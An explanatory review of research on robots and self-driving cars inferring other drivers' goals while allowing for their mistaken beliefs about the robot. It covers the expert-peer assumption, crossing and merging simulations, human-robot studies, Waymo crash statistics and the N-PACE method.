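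Each robot now sees a push of 8.5 where it expected 12.5. Under "blame me", it lowers its estimate of the other's number by the whole difference, from 17.6 to 13.6. This is well below the true 16 because much of the shortfall came from the other robot's own mistake. In the next two rounds, both push with 12.25 and then about 6.6, moving further from 10 each time. If each robot subtracted 0.4 instead of 0.6, the errors would shrink.

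A robot that follows "blame all" considers what the other expected. If it knows that the other expected 12.5, it adds 0.6 × 12.5 = 7.5 to the observed 8.5 and gets 16. According to Kambam, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues designed reaches the true values in two time steps. But a robot can work out what the others expect only because they all run the same learning algorithm from the same starting estimates. Human drivers don't run that algorithm, so a robot that deals with people has to guess what they expect.

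Ren and colleagues applied the idea to drivers, who have conflicting goals and more complicated cost functions. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, then measured how much it helped. They call the problem *double-blindness* because neither driver knows the other's intent. They simulated 50 encounters for each pairing of types and recorded the probability the robot assigned to the driver's true type, averaged over 100 time steps.

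| Robot | Driver | Empathetic | Expert-peer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 73% | 53% | 0.03 |
| Careful | Aggressive | 84% | 74% | 0.11 |
| Aggressive | Careful | 82% | 85% | 0.62 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 81% | 75% | 0.39 |

The difference was statistically significant only when both cars were careful. Wang and colleagues find this intuitive, because an aggressive driver often does things that only an aggressive driver would do, whatever they think of the robot. An aggressive robot makes its type obvious, so the driver soon stops being wrong about it. Allowing for the driver's mistakes about the robot therefore helps most when neither car's behavior makes its type obvious.

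The p-values do not fit the other figures, however. Wang and colleagues report standard deviations of about eight points when a careful robot is paired with an aggressive driver. With 50 paired runs, a gap of ten points should give a p-value far below 0.01. Either the test used fewer runs or some of the numbers are wrong. The conditions also favoured both estimators, since the simulated cars followed exactly the driving strategy that the estimators assumed.

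Wang and colleagues add that their robot often misjudged what the driver thought of it, because it based that part of the estimate only on the latest action. Allowing for the possibility that the driver was wrong still helped, because the robot could then consider explanations that the expert-peer robot had excluded.

The same kind of misreading can happen when a robot is wrong about capabilities. In another of their simulations, the robot assumed that the other car could accelerate and brake ten times as hard as it really could. The other car was accelerating as hard as possible, which should have counted as 3 on the robot's scale, but the robot interpreted it as 0.3. That was closer to the −1 it expected from a driver about to give way than to the 3 it expected from one going first. The robot therefore mistook the car's limited acceleration for a sign that the driver would give way, so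 it sped up, and the cars collided.

### The crossing experiment

Chen and colleagues objected that earlier demonstrations used hand-picked situations. To find out in which interactions empathy matters, they systematically varied the drivers' starting positions and types, and the shared belief. All the drivers were simulated, including those that stood in for people.

In Chen's account, each car started between 15 and 20 metres along a 70-metre road that the other road crossed in the middle. At 18 metres per second, the cars reached the crossing in about a second, which left time for roughly 20 decisions. Neither could have stopped, because full braking from that speed takes about 32 metres and each had at most 19. To pass safely, one car had to pull ahead while the other slowed.

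How far ahead the front car had to be depended on the drivers' types. The penalty applied while both cars were inside a zone around the crossing, which was 4.5 metres long for aggressive drivers and 7.5 metres for careful ones. To avoid it, the front car had to leave the zone before the rear car entered, which was sometimes impossible. If two careful cars start level at the 20-metre mark and one accelerates fully while the other brakes fully, the rear car enters the zone after about 0.7 seconds, when the front car is still almost 4 metres from leaving it. These cars would incur the penalty even if each knew the other's goals perfectly.

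Both cars began with the same belief, which gave each car an 80% chance of being careful in half of the scenarios and an 80% chance of being aggressive in the other half. It also put 80% on the less noisy of the two values of λ. The true types were either both aggressive or both careful, so the belief was mostly right or mostly wrong about both cars. When it was wrong, the true combination of types started with a probability of only about 2.6%, compared with 41% for the most probable false one.

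Chen and colleagues ran each scenario with two empathetic cars and again with two expert-peer cars, and compared the two cars' total reward. Both kinds of car used the neural networks that approximated the solutions to the games with known goals. The networks were least reliable when two aggressive cars started level, where the average error in the slopes of the value function was about 84%. The slopes indicate how much a small change in position or speed is worth, and the cars used them both to choose their own actions and to interpret each other's. Chen notes that a few simulated cars drove through the collision zone even when they knew the correct types and had nothing to estimate, so some of the bad outcomes came from the networks.

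### When the shared belief was wrong

When the cars had a wrong belief, the empathetic ones earned more total reward than the expert-peer ones and drove through the collision zone less often. Chen and colleagues also checked which of the four solved games a car was using at each step. The empathetic cars tended to use the right one when they were behind, while the expert-peer cars never did. Chen and colleagues suspect that the behavior of the car in front reveals more about its driver. If the leading car barely speeds up, its driver must not mind the other car being close, so the car behind can tell that the leading driver is aggressive.

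In Chen's results, averaged over 36 combinations of starting positions, the empathetic cars scored about 1,562 points more than the expert-peer cars when both were aggressive, and about 1,341 more when both were careful. For comparison, a car loses more than 1,000 points for each time step in the collision zone, while the penalty for steering clear is usually small.

In one encounter, two aggressive cars started at 16 and 15 metres, each believing the other was careful. The empathetic cars quickly corrected this belief. The one in front sped up, the other slowed down, and the reward was −39.9. The expert-peer cars never corrected it, and the reward was −4,686.74. About twelve such encounters out of the 36 would account for the entire average difference, even if the two methods did equally well in the rest.

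Chen also compared the empathetic cars with cars that used the correct types from the start. Aggressive empathetic cars did about as well as their correctly informed counterparts, but careful ones scored about 1,419 points less. For careful cars, empathetic estimation therefore recovered only about half of the points lost to the wrong belief. The losses came mainly when the two cars started nearly level, when it is also hardest to tell who should go first.

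In Chen and colleagues' simulations, two aggressive expert-peer cars never recognized each other as aggressive. The worked example does not predict this failure. In that example, an expert-peer robot that met an aggressive driver gave a 92% probability that the driver was aggressive, while the robot that allowed for a mistake gave only 63%. The expert-peer robot was overconfident, but it would have judged the driver correctly.

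A likely reason is that neither car considered the correct explanation. Each car took the other to be careful, so it drove as if it were the only aggressive one. Neither could consider that the other was making the same mistake, because each assumed that the other knew its true type. Each car therefore chose whichever remaining type better fitted the other's actions. That type was false in the simulations, but it would have been true in the worked example. Because the expert-peer assumption doesn't push the estimate in a fixed direction, an engineer can't correct for it by making the robot slightly more inclined to judge others aggressive.

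### When the shared belief was right

When both cars started with the right belief, the choice of estimator made little difference. Chen found that cars with either estimator kept to the right policies and followed much the same paths as cars that knew the types.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that their hypothesis, that empathy leads to higher total reward, passed in this case too. But they defined it very weakly, requiring only that the empathetic cars do better from some set of starting positions. A single favourable position would satisfy it, even if the empathetic cars did worse from every other position.

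In the more cautious 2020 preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that empathy did not hurt when the belief was right, and that it improved the estimates and the rewards when the belief was wrong. The project's poster, *Scalable and Customizable Intent Inference and Motion Planning*, lists a later version under the 2021 robotics conference ICRA. According to that version's abstract, the expert-peer assumption "causes high safety risks" and empathy is "necessary for avoiding collisions" when the cars have false beliefs about each other.

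The published evidence supports the earlier wording better. Neither version gives a collision rate, only plots of the cars' paths and rewards. For careful cars, many of the bad outcomes were what Chen calls pseudo-collisions, in which the cars passed uncomfortably close but did not necessarily touch. A large loss of reward may therefore mean either a collision or a near miss. Some empathetic cars also ended up in the collision zone, so empathy was not enough to prevent bad outcomes.

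### Pairings the experiment left out

Chen and colleagues compared the two estimators only in scenarios where both cars had the same type. They also solved the games for mixed pairs but did not use them in the comparison. With a careful robot and an aggressive driver, it matters a great deal whether the robot can tell which kind of driver it has met. The misreading reported by Ren and colleagues involved such a pair, as did a run by Wang and colleagues in which an expert-peer robot approached too fast and had to brake hard after less than a second.

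The shared belief was also wrong about both cars, so the experiment does not separate the harm caused by the robot's false prior about people from the harm caused by people's false prior about the robot. Only the second kind of harm is specific to the expert-peer assumption. On a real road, the mistake could easily be one-sided. A company with years of driving data may have a fairly accurate idea of how many drivers are aggressive, while those drivers know little about its cars.

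The simulated drivers also knew which types were possible, started from the same probabilities as the robot, and updated them with the same formula at every step. They always took the action they calculated to be best. A person with one second to react is unlikely to do any of this, and the method may work less well if the robot's model of the person's beliefs is wrong.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing other situations, such as roundabouts and lane changes, and planning with the full set of probabilities instead of the single best guess. Soltanian and Zhang have since developed a method for mutual learning in games with more complicated physics.

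Finally, in Chen and colleagues' experiment, either both cars were empathetic or neither was. When two empathetic cars do well, part of the benefit may come from the other car's better estimates, which a manufacturer cannot provide if a person is driving that car. The experiment did not include the case that matters most for human-robot interaction, in which an empathetic robot meets a driver who may assume that the robot can tell what they want.

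## Do real people misjudge robots, and does it cause accidents?

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, drivers misjudged each other because the researchers gave them false beliefs at the start. Real people bring their own beliefs, which experiments suggest they form from slight cues, some of which have little to do with what the robot is trying to do. It is much harder to establish whether the resulting mistakes cause accidents. Some robotaxi crashes may have happened this way, but crash reports describe what the vehicles did and rarely mention what anyone expected.

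### How people form expectations of a robot

BBC Science Focus' *Robots need to act more human-like to help us bond with them* describes experiments in which people watched documentary videos beside iCub, a humanoid robot. In some sessions, the robot responded to the videos with sounds and facial expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. In others, it only beeped and moved mechanically. Before and after the session, participants looked at pictures of the robot doing things like using tools, and judged its intentions. Those who sat with the expressive robot were more likely to attribute its actions to thought, intent and emotion.

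One session was enough to change how people explained a robot's actions, even though its reaction to a film reveals nothing about why it picks up a tool. The experiments tested whether people see intentions in a robot, not whether they guess the right ones. But the two are connected, because someone who thinks a robot acts on purpose will look for a purpose when it pauses. Beliefs about an agent also seem to affect how people read its gaze. Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues, in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, cite earlier findings that people interpret an agent's gaze differently if they perceive the agent as sentient.

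People also interpret a robot's failure to act. *Enryo* is a Japanese word for holding back out of consideration for others. In *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining*, Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a person and an artificial agent catch apples. People who thought the agent was showing enryo tended to take more initiative themselves. This is an association, and the influence may partly run the other way, because people who like to take the initiative may be quicker to see restraint as courtesy.

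The same interpretation could cause trouble at a crossing. Suppose a robotaxi pauses because its software can't identify an object by the road. A driver who thinks the robotaxi is being courteous will go, perhaps just as it identifies the object and sets off again. An expert-peer robotaxi would also misjudge the driver.

### Two people and a couch

People also have to guess what other people want, and how they do this is a useful baseline for studying how they do it with robots. Wang, Shintre and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded Rational Game-theoretical Modeling of Human Joint Actions with Incomplete Information*, asked 30 people to work in pairs to move a long virtual object, such as a couch, to a target position. They used haptic interfaces, which are hand controls that let the user feel forces. Each person controlled one end of the object and could push only at right angles to it, so the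 pair had to cooperate.

Shintre (2020) describes a closely related experiment in the thesis *Experimental Analysis on Collaborative Human Behavior in a Physical Interaction Environment*. Both partners knew where the couch had to go, but neither knew the other's cost function, which is how the other weighed effort against getting the couch to the target. Shintre calls this "complete information" because both knew the goal. In Harsanyi's terms, the information is incomplete because each partner's cost function is private.

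For each pair, Wang, Shintre and colleagues fitted a model with six parts:

(W₁, Ŵ₁, W₂, Ŵ₂, λ₁, λ₂)

W₁ is a set of weights for what the first person cares about, and Ŵ₁ is the second person's estimate of those weights. W₂ and Ŵ₂ are the same with the roles reversed. Each person in the model works out an equilibrium from their own weights and their estimate of the partner's, expects the partner to follow it exactly, and chooses their own push with some noise, the amount of which depends on their value of λ. A computer search looked for the values that best reproduced how the couch had moved.

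The model can therefore represent each person's mistakes about the other, which an expert-peer robot's model of a person cannot. But it infers those mistakes from movement alone. Someone who pushes weakly may dislike effort or may expect their partner to do most of the work, and different combinations of weights and beliefs can produce much the same motion. So a good fit doesn't prove that the participants held the beliefs in the model.

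The main result is that the noisy model came closer to the participants' actual movements than one in which both people always chose the best action. Some improvement was likely because the noisy model has two more parameters to adjust. The other model's error is more informative. It had no way to represent clumsy pushes, so it counted them as a lack of motivation and underestimated how much people cared about reaching the target. An expert-peer robot makes a similar error when it attributes the effects of a driver's false belief to the driver's preferences. In both cases, the model leaves out one cause of behaviour, and the effects of that cause distort its estimate of the person's goals.

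Wang, Shintre and colleagues also noticed that partners never started pushing at the same moment. They called the first to push the leader and the other the follower, and measured each person's effort as the total force they applied over the trial. The more the leader's effort exceeded the follower's, the closer the couch ended up to the target (p = 0.003). This suggests that people who are unsure of each other can settle their roles by acting, as drivers do when one creeps forward at a crossing. It doesn't show that strong leadership caused the better results, since a pair that understood each other well might also have found it easier to let one person lead.

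All the participants knew that their partners were human. Shintre expects people to behave similarly, though not identically, with robots. The difference could matter a lot here, because people moving a couch together can draw on years of experience with other people, and few have comparable experience with robots.

### Can people tell a robot from a human partner?

In *Human-Like Robot Action Policy Through Game-Theoretic Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved empathetic estimation from simulation to tests with people. They designed several ways for a robot to choose its actions, which differed in three respects. The robot's inference about its partner was either empathetic or non-empathetic. Its planning was either reactive, responding to what it expected the partner to do, or proactive, also considering how its own actions would influence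 the partner. Ren and colleagues (2019) had made the same distinction between reactive and proactive planning for cars. Finally, the robot's style of action was either "ego" or "nonego", in Sheng and colleagues' terms.

In the first series of experiments, participants worked with a partner and then judged whether it was human, as in a Turing test. Their answers indicated that robots combining empathetic inference with proactive planning behaved in a human-like way. A second series used more complex collaborative tasks and gave consistent results. Sheng and colleagues conclude that a robot needs both empathy and proactive planning to act like a person.

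The result supports empathetic estimation only indirectly, because participants judged whether their partner seemed human, not whether the robot had estimated their goals correctly or whether they had understood the robot's. A robot can also seem human for other reasons. In the two studies reported in *Human-Like Motion Planning Based on Game Theoretic Decision Making* (2019), participants couldn't distinguish human motion from motion produced by a game-theoretic planner, but they could distinguish it from motion produced by two established methods. Reciprocal velocity obstacles makes each mover share the responsibility for avoiding a collision, and social forces treats people as if their goals pulled them and other people pushed them away. A robot's motion may therefore look human if the robot takes account of how people react to it, even if it doesn't allow for their false beliefs.

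Human-like behaviour could still reduce misunderstandings, because people could apply what they know about other people. But it could also encourage them to apply that knowledge where it doesn't hold. Someone who has found that a robotaxi drives much like a careful person may not expect a software restriction to make it stop on a freeway.

### What robotaxi crashes look like

Companies in the United States must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines reports on 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was injured or an airbag inflated. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The last column of the table is a guess at what the driver behind might have wrongly expected.

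| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes | Possible false expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or light | 24 | It was about to pull away |
| Moving | 13 | It would not slow down |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 | It would go first |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 | It would drive on |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 | None specific to robots |

A driver looking at a phone could have caused any of these crashes. Inattention is especially plausible at a red light, where nobody expects a car to move. A false expectation is easier to imagine at a stop sign, where a driver may see the car in front creep forward, look left for a gap in the traffic, and hit the car when it stops again. The six crashes while yielding are perhaps the most likely to involve a false expectation, because the driver behind may have thought that the robotaxi had no reason to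 wait, although a human driver might have yielded too.

The proportion of crashes from behind is high partly because other kinds of crash have become rare, so it doesn't by itself show that robotaxis surprise people. Waymo compares its injury crashes over 220.6 million driverless miles, up to March 2026, with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It sorts them into the same eleven types as an earlier comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

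| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 139 | 73 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 57 | 11 |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 |

Waymo's cars had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected with human drivers. Most other kinds of injury crash were much further below the expected number, so front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the expected total.

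### How often do people hit robotaxis from behind?

A driver's false expectation about a robotaxi could explain a front-to-rear crash only if the driver hit the robotaxi from behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, separated these crashes from those in which the robotaxi hit the vehicle ahead. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Other vehicles ran into the back of the Waymos 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars.

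Companies must report even minor contact, while human drivers often don't call the police after a small collision. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of the robotaxi crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes of all kinds, so the 40% figure is based on at most a few dozen crashes from behind.

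Waymo's injury figures suggest a smaller difference. In an ordinary rear-end crash, one car hits the other, so the Waymo should be the car that is hit in about half of the 139 expected crashes, or about 70. If Waymos almost never run into anyone else, nearly all of the 73 actual crashes involved someone driving into the back of a Waymo. On this rough calculation, people caused injuries by rear-ending Waymos about as often as they would have by rear-ending human-driven cars. The two results count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo raises the human figure to allow for injuries that nobody reported to the police. Neither result shows people running into robotaxis much more often than into other cars.

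This doesn't rule out an effect of false expectations, because other differences could hide it. A car that brakes early and gently gives the driver behind more time to react. Drivers who know that robotaxis are cautious may also keep a greater distance, which would prevent some crashes.

Another difficulty is that a car that stops more often gives other drivers more chances to hit it. If a robotaxi were hit 40% less often per mile than a human-driven car but stopped in front of other cars twice as often per mile, it would be hit 70% less often per stop. If it stopped only half as often, it would be hit 20% more often per stop. Taxis stop for passengers in places where private cars don't, so the fairest comparison would be with human taxi drivers. But Waymo says no public data source gives both the crashes and the mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers in a form that others can verify.

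### Too much caution

If Waymo's cars often went first because they underestimated other drivers' aggression, the mistake should lead to injury crashes at intersections. The cars had only 13 of these crashes, or one for every 17 million miles, which is 96% fewer than expected. The figures leave out near misses, and they cover intersections with traffic lights, where drivers have less to negotiate. Still, a rate this low would be unlikely if the cars regularly made this mistake.

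According to Understanding AI, when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. An overcautious car may stop where people expect it to continue. In Palo Alto in December 2025, a Waymo turning right stopped in the crosswalk to let a cyclist pass. The cyclist entered against a red light, hit the side of the car and suffered minor injuries. Understanding AI suggests the collision might not have happened if the car had kept moving. The cyclist may have expected the car to clear the crosswalk, or may never have looked.

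A car from Zoox, another robotaxi company, was in a left-turn lane when an oncoming car, also waiting to turn left, "accelerated abruptly". The Zoox braked, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The robot had to guess what the oncoming driver would do, and the driver behind had to guess how the robot would respond, possibly without having seen the oncoming car. The driver behind might still have been surprised even if they had known the robot's goals perfectly.

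### Restrictions that other drivers can't see

Two incidents show how a robot's private characteristics can matter on the road. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified to drive on freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area, braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes, according to a passenger. Both restrictions were part of the car's type, and other drivers could not see them.

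Nobody crashed in Miami, though several cars had to swerve. On US 101, four vehicles got around the stopped Waymo without trouble. More than two minutes after it had stopped, an SUV entering the freeway tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two passengers complained of back pain. The hidden restriction explains why the Waymo was there, but it is less clear that a false belief about the Waymo explains the crash, because the SUV's driver was already steering around it when the crash happened and it had been stopped for some time.

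Other drivers judge such stops by what they expect human drivers to do. When Understanding AI asked the law professor Bryant Walker Smith about a Waymo that another vehicle hit in a no-stopping zone, Smith said that one could ask whether stopping there was lawful or "would a taxi stop here?" The second question is closer to what a driver behind would have in mind, so a robotaxi can obey every rule and still surprise the drivers around it.

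### Why the crash data can't settle the question

None of these sources isolates the other driver's belief as the cause of a crash. Companies sometimes report why their own car acted as it did. Waymo, for example, wrote that one of its cars stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, though there may not have been one. But to tell a false expectation from inattention, an investigator would also need to know where the driver behind was looking and what they expected the robotaxi to do. Even a confirmed false expectation might have nothing to do with robots, since people also run into human drivers who brake unexpectedly.

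The reports also don't show whether the robotaxi's software allowed for people's false beliefs about the car. A low crash rate is therefore no evidence that the expert-peer assumption is harmless, because the software may not rely on that assumption, or may rely on it but avoid crashes by driving cautiously.

Most of this evidence comes from one company, Waymo. Tesla removes the descriptions of what happened from its public crash reports, and Zoox and May Mobility operate far fewer cars. In China, Apollo Go had passed 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the government publishes no crash data. A company whose cars drove more assertively than Waymo's might have fewer rear-end crashes and more crashes at intersections.

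## How can a robot track what a person believes about it?

To allow for a person's mistakes about it, a robot needs a running estimate of what the person thinks its goals are. Chen and colleagues' method gives a rough estimate by picking the most likely of sixteen combinations of types. Soltanian and Zhang developed a finer method, N-PACE (nonlinear peer-aware cost estimation), and presented the final version in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In N-PACE, θ can take any value in a range, and the robot predicts how each of its actions will change the person's estimate of it.

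Soltanian and Zhang have tested N-PACE only in simulations, where software controls both agents, but the method is easier to follow if we think of one agent as a robot and the other as a person.

### What the robot does at each step

If each agent's θ is a single number, the robot stores three numbers:

- θ_R, its own true reward parameter
- θ̂_P, its estimate of the person's θ
- θ̂_R, its record of what the person currently takes θ_R to be

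The third number is a second-order belief, reduced to a best guess. At every step, which lasts a tenth of a second in the simulations, the robot does the following:

1. It solves the game for θ_R and θ̂_P, which gives it a policy, and takes the action that the policy prescribes.
2. It solves a second game for θ̂_R and θ̂_P, in which it has the goals that the person attributes to it. The solution predicts what the person will do and what the person expects the robot to do.
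3. It compares both agents' actual actions with these predictions.
4. It adjusts θ̂_P to reduce its error about the person. It also adjusts θ̂_R in the way the person would after seeing the robot do something unexpected.

The adjustment to θ̂_R simulates the person's learning. Suppose a person thinks a robotaxi is careful, but it speeds up towards the crossing. The software lowers θ̂_R because the person has probably concluded that the car is more aggressive than they thought.

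Solving two games ten times a second requires an approximation. The solver starts with a guess at both policies and simulates the path they produce. Near that path, it replaces the equations of motion with linear ones and the costs with quadratic ones. It then solves this simpler game with standard equations, which gives new policies and a new path. The solver repeats this until the path stops changing. The result is a *local* Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by slightly changing its own actions. When either car could reasonably go first, the solver may therefore find only one of the two outcomes.

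The robot also has to calculate how its prediction would change if θ̂_P were slightly different. Doing this exactly would require tracing the effect through every iteration of the solver. Soltanian and Zhang instead hold the final path fixed and calculate the effect only in the last simplified game.

### One changed symbol

N-PACE differs from the expert-peer method in a single place. Both use the same rule to update the estimate of the person:

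new θ̂_P = θ̂_P − α × slope × (predicted action − observed action)

The slope is how much the predicted action changes when θ̂_P rises by one, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves at each step. The methods differ in how they predict the action from the person's policy π_P:

Expert-peer: predicted action = π_P(state; θ̂_P, θ_R)

N-PACE: predicted action = π_P(state; θ̂_P, θ̂_R)

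The expert-peer robot assumes that the person knows its true θ, while the N-PACE robot uses the value that the person seems to believe is correct.

In the example of two robots pushing a load, each mistook the other's 16 for 17.6, so it expected a push of 12.5 but saw one of 8.5. An expert-peer robot expects 12.5 because it assumes the other robot knows its true number. An N-PACE robot has recorded that the other robot believes the N-PACE robot's number is also 17.6, so it expects 11, the equilibrium push for two robots with 17.6.

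In this game, raising a robot's number by one unit makes it push about 1.56 units harder. Suppose each robot corrects its estimate by just enough to explain the error in its prediction. The N-PACE robot's prediction was 2.5 too high, so it lowers its estimate by 1.6, from 17.6 to the true value of 16. The expert-peer robot's prediction was 4 too high, so it lowers its estimate by 2.56, to 15.04, which is below the true value.

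The N-PACE robot gets the exact answer because it knows that the other robot's estimate was 17.6. It can know this in Soltanian and Zhang's basic setting because both agents start from the same pair of estimates, observe the same actions and know each other's learning dynamics, so they hold identical values of θ̂_P and θ̂_R at every step. They may use different learning rules, as long as each knows the other's.

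### How one error feeds another

Soltanian and Zhang's Proposition 1 compares how the errors change over time under the two methods. For a simple case, suppose each agent's θ is a single number, there is no measurement noise, and the person's action is M times their own θ plus a part that depends on their estimate of the robot. Let c be how much the action falls when that estimate rises by one. Let e_P be the error in the robot's estimate of the person, and e_R the error in the person's estimate of the robot.

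Expert-peer: new e_P = (1 − αM²) e_P − αMc e_R

N-PACE: new e_P = (1 − αM²) e_P

In the first equation, the person's error about the robot feeds into the robot's error about the person. If the person also makes the expert-peer assumption, the robot's error feeds into the person's in the same way. The second equation has no cross term because the N-PACE robot's prediction uses the same estimate of θ_R that the person acted on. The estimate's contribution cancels when the robot subtracts the observed action from the predicted one.

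For example, let M = 1 and c = 1.5, so both agents' actions depend more on their guess about the other than on their own goals. Suppose the robot's estimate of the person is 1 too high and the person's estimate of the robot is 1 too low. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the robot's new error under the expert-peer assumption is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. The person's error also grows by 5%, and both errors keep growing by 5% per step. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but never makes the errors shrink. With N-PACE, each error shrinks by 10% per step.

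The expert-peer method does not always fail. In the pushing example, c is only 0.6 times M, and two expert-peer robots would reach the true values if they corrected their estimates in small enough steps. Under the proposition's conditions, N-PACE is guaranteed to converge, but the expert-peer method can fail whatever the learning rate.

These conditions are fairly restrictive. θ may shift the cost function but not change its curvature, as when θ is the position of a goal and the cost is the squared distance from it. The coefficients in the policies must stay within fixed limits, the agents must learn by the update rule above, and the learning rate α must be small. The actions must also keep revealing θ, a condition control engineers call *persistent excitation*. A driver on an empty road reveals nothing about how much they mind close passes. If the observations are noisy, a fixed α leaves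 a lasting error, and the agents have to reduce α gradually to remove it.

The proof also requires the robot's record of the person's estimate to be correct. If the record is wrong, the cross term comes back, multiplied by the error in the record. The expert-peer assumption can be seen as an N-PACE record in which the person is always fully informed, so it does the most damage when the person is most mistaken.

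The landing task below satisfies the condition on the cost function because θ is a target position. The two driving tasks do not, because θ multiplies the penalty for closeness and so changes its curvature. For driving, the only support for N-PACE comes from the simulations.

### Landing a spacecraft together

In the first simulation, a person and an autonomous system share control of a lander in a setting without gravity. The person controls only the lander's tilt, and the system controls only its thrust, which acts in the direction of the tilt. They have five seconds to bring the lander from (−5, 8) to (5, −5), but the person knows only the horizontal target and the system knows only the vertical one. Each therefore has to work out the other's target from how the other steers.

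The two agents want the same landing, and their objectives differ only in that each agent tries to limit its own effort. Even so, the expert-peer assumption made the estimates overshoot, and the lander came down in the wrong place. This is probably because the person's tilting depends partly on where they think the vertical target is, but the expert-peer system attributes all of it to the horizontal target.

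With N-PACE, the lander ended up closer to the target and followed much the same path as when both agents knew both numbers. Both agents also had lower total costs than with the expert-peer method. A third method, which fitted a simple rule to the partner's past actions and planned around it without modeling the interaction as a game, missed the target too. This was a single scenario with one pair of targets, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

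### Merging with the wrong idea of the other's beliefs

In the second simulation, a red car merges into a blue car's lane. Each car's θ lies between 0 and 100, and a lower value again means a more aggressive driver. The blue car has θ = 5 and the red car has θ = 80, but each initially assumes that the other has θ = 100.

When both cars know the true values, the red car lets the blue one go first. The N-PACE cars did the same after a short delay. With the expert-peer assumption, the merge became dangerous, and in the 2025 preprint the cars collided. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge there that the assumption doesn't always lead to a collision, and that they chose starting conditions in which it did.

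The more useful test starts the robot with a wrong record of the other's beliefs. In 50 runs, Soltanian and Zhang drew each car's guess at the other's initial estimate at random from 30 to 170, although the true figure was 100. N-PACE still found the other car's θ in every run and did better than the expert-peer method. It also worked in another 50 runs where each car was wrong by up to 55% about the initial variance in the other's belief, which affects how fast the other learns. N-PACE began to diverge when the errors in the initial estimates exceeded 70%.

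N-PACE can tolerate some error in its starting guess about the person's estimate of the robot, because the person and the software both update from the same actions. As the person sees more of those actions, their estimate moves towards the robot's true θ, and the robot's record of that estimate moves the same way. The two therefore tend to end up close together even if they start apart. The expert-peer robot can't correct this kind of error because it never revises what it assumes the person knows.

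In both sets of runs, however, the robot had the right kind of learning rule for the other car and was wrong only about where the learning started or how fast it went.

### Three hundred crossings

The third simulation puts two cars at a crossing. Soltanian and Zhang drew 300 pairs of θ values at random from 20 to 50, one value for each car, and ran every method on them. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, both cars always used the same method.

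Besides N-PACE and the expert-peer method, they tested *worst-case planning*, in which a car doesn't try to learn the other's θ and chooses the action that is best if θ has its most unfavourable value. They also tested N-PACE with *signalling*, which adds a term to the robot's cost:

η (θ̂_R − θ_R)²

This term penalizes the robot for being misunderstood. The larger the weight η, the more task performance the robot will sacrifice to correct the person's estimate. Soltanian and Zhang count only the error that will remain after the person's next update. Planning a whole series of informative actions would be ideal, but the robot would have to predict the person's learning over the entire encounter, and every step of that prediction means solving another game.

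| Method | Collisions in 300 runs | Average crossing time (s) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both θ known | 0 | 1.497 | 5.00 |
| Expert-peer | 13 | 1.593 | 4.92 |
| Worst-case planning | 2 | 1.651 | 6.23 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 | 4.86 |
| N-PACE, signalling with η = 0.1 | 1 | 1.521 | 5.42 |
| N-PACE, signalling with η = 1 | 0 | 1.499 | 5.44 |
| N-PACE, signalling with η = 10 | 0 | 1.489 | 5.45 |

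N-PACE alone had fewer collisions than the expert-peer method but saved no time. Soltanian and Zhang attribute its four remaining collisions to the speed of learning. An average crossing takes 1.6 seconds, which allows only about 16 updates. Signalling helps because the other car doesn't have to wait for informative behaviour to occur by chance. With η = 1, the cars crossed about as fast as if they had known each other's θ, but accelerated and braked about 12% harder than with N-PACE alone.

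Worst-case planning was the slowest method and took the most effort, but it still led to two collisions, possibly because it accounts for the worst value of the other car's θ but not for the other car being wrong about the robot.

The counts are too small to support most of these comparisons. The preprint reported 12 expert-peer collisions, and the final version reports 13. Because every method was tested on the same 300 pairs, the p-value for 13 against 4 depends on how many pairs collided under both methods. It is between 0.004 and 0.05, so that difference is probably real. The difference between 4 and 0 could easily be chance, with a p-value of at least 0.12, and so could the difference between 2 and 4. Zero collisions in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would be far too high for a real road.

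### What "never hurts" means

Soltanian and Zhang summarize their result about signalling as "intent communication never hurts". They prove this for the error in the other agent's estimate, but not for performance on the task.

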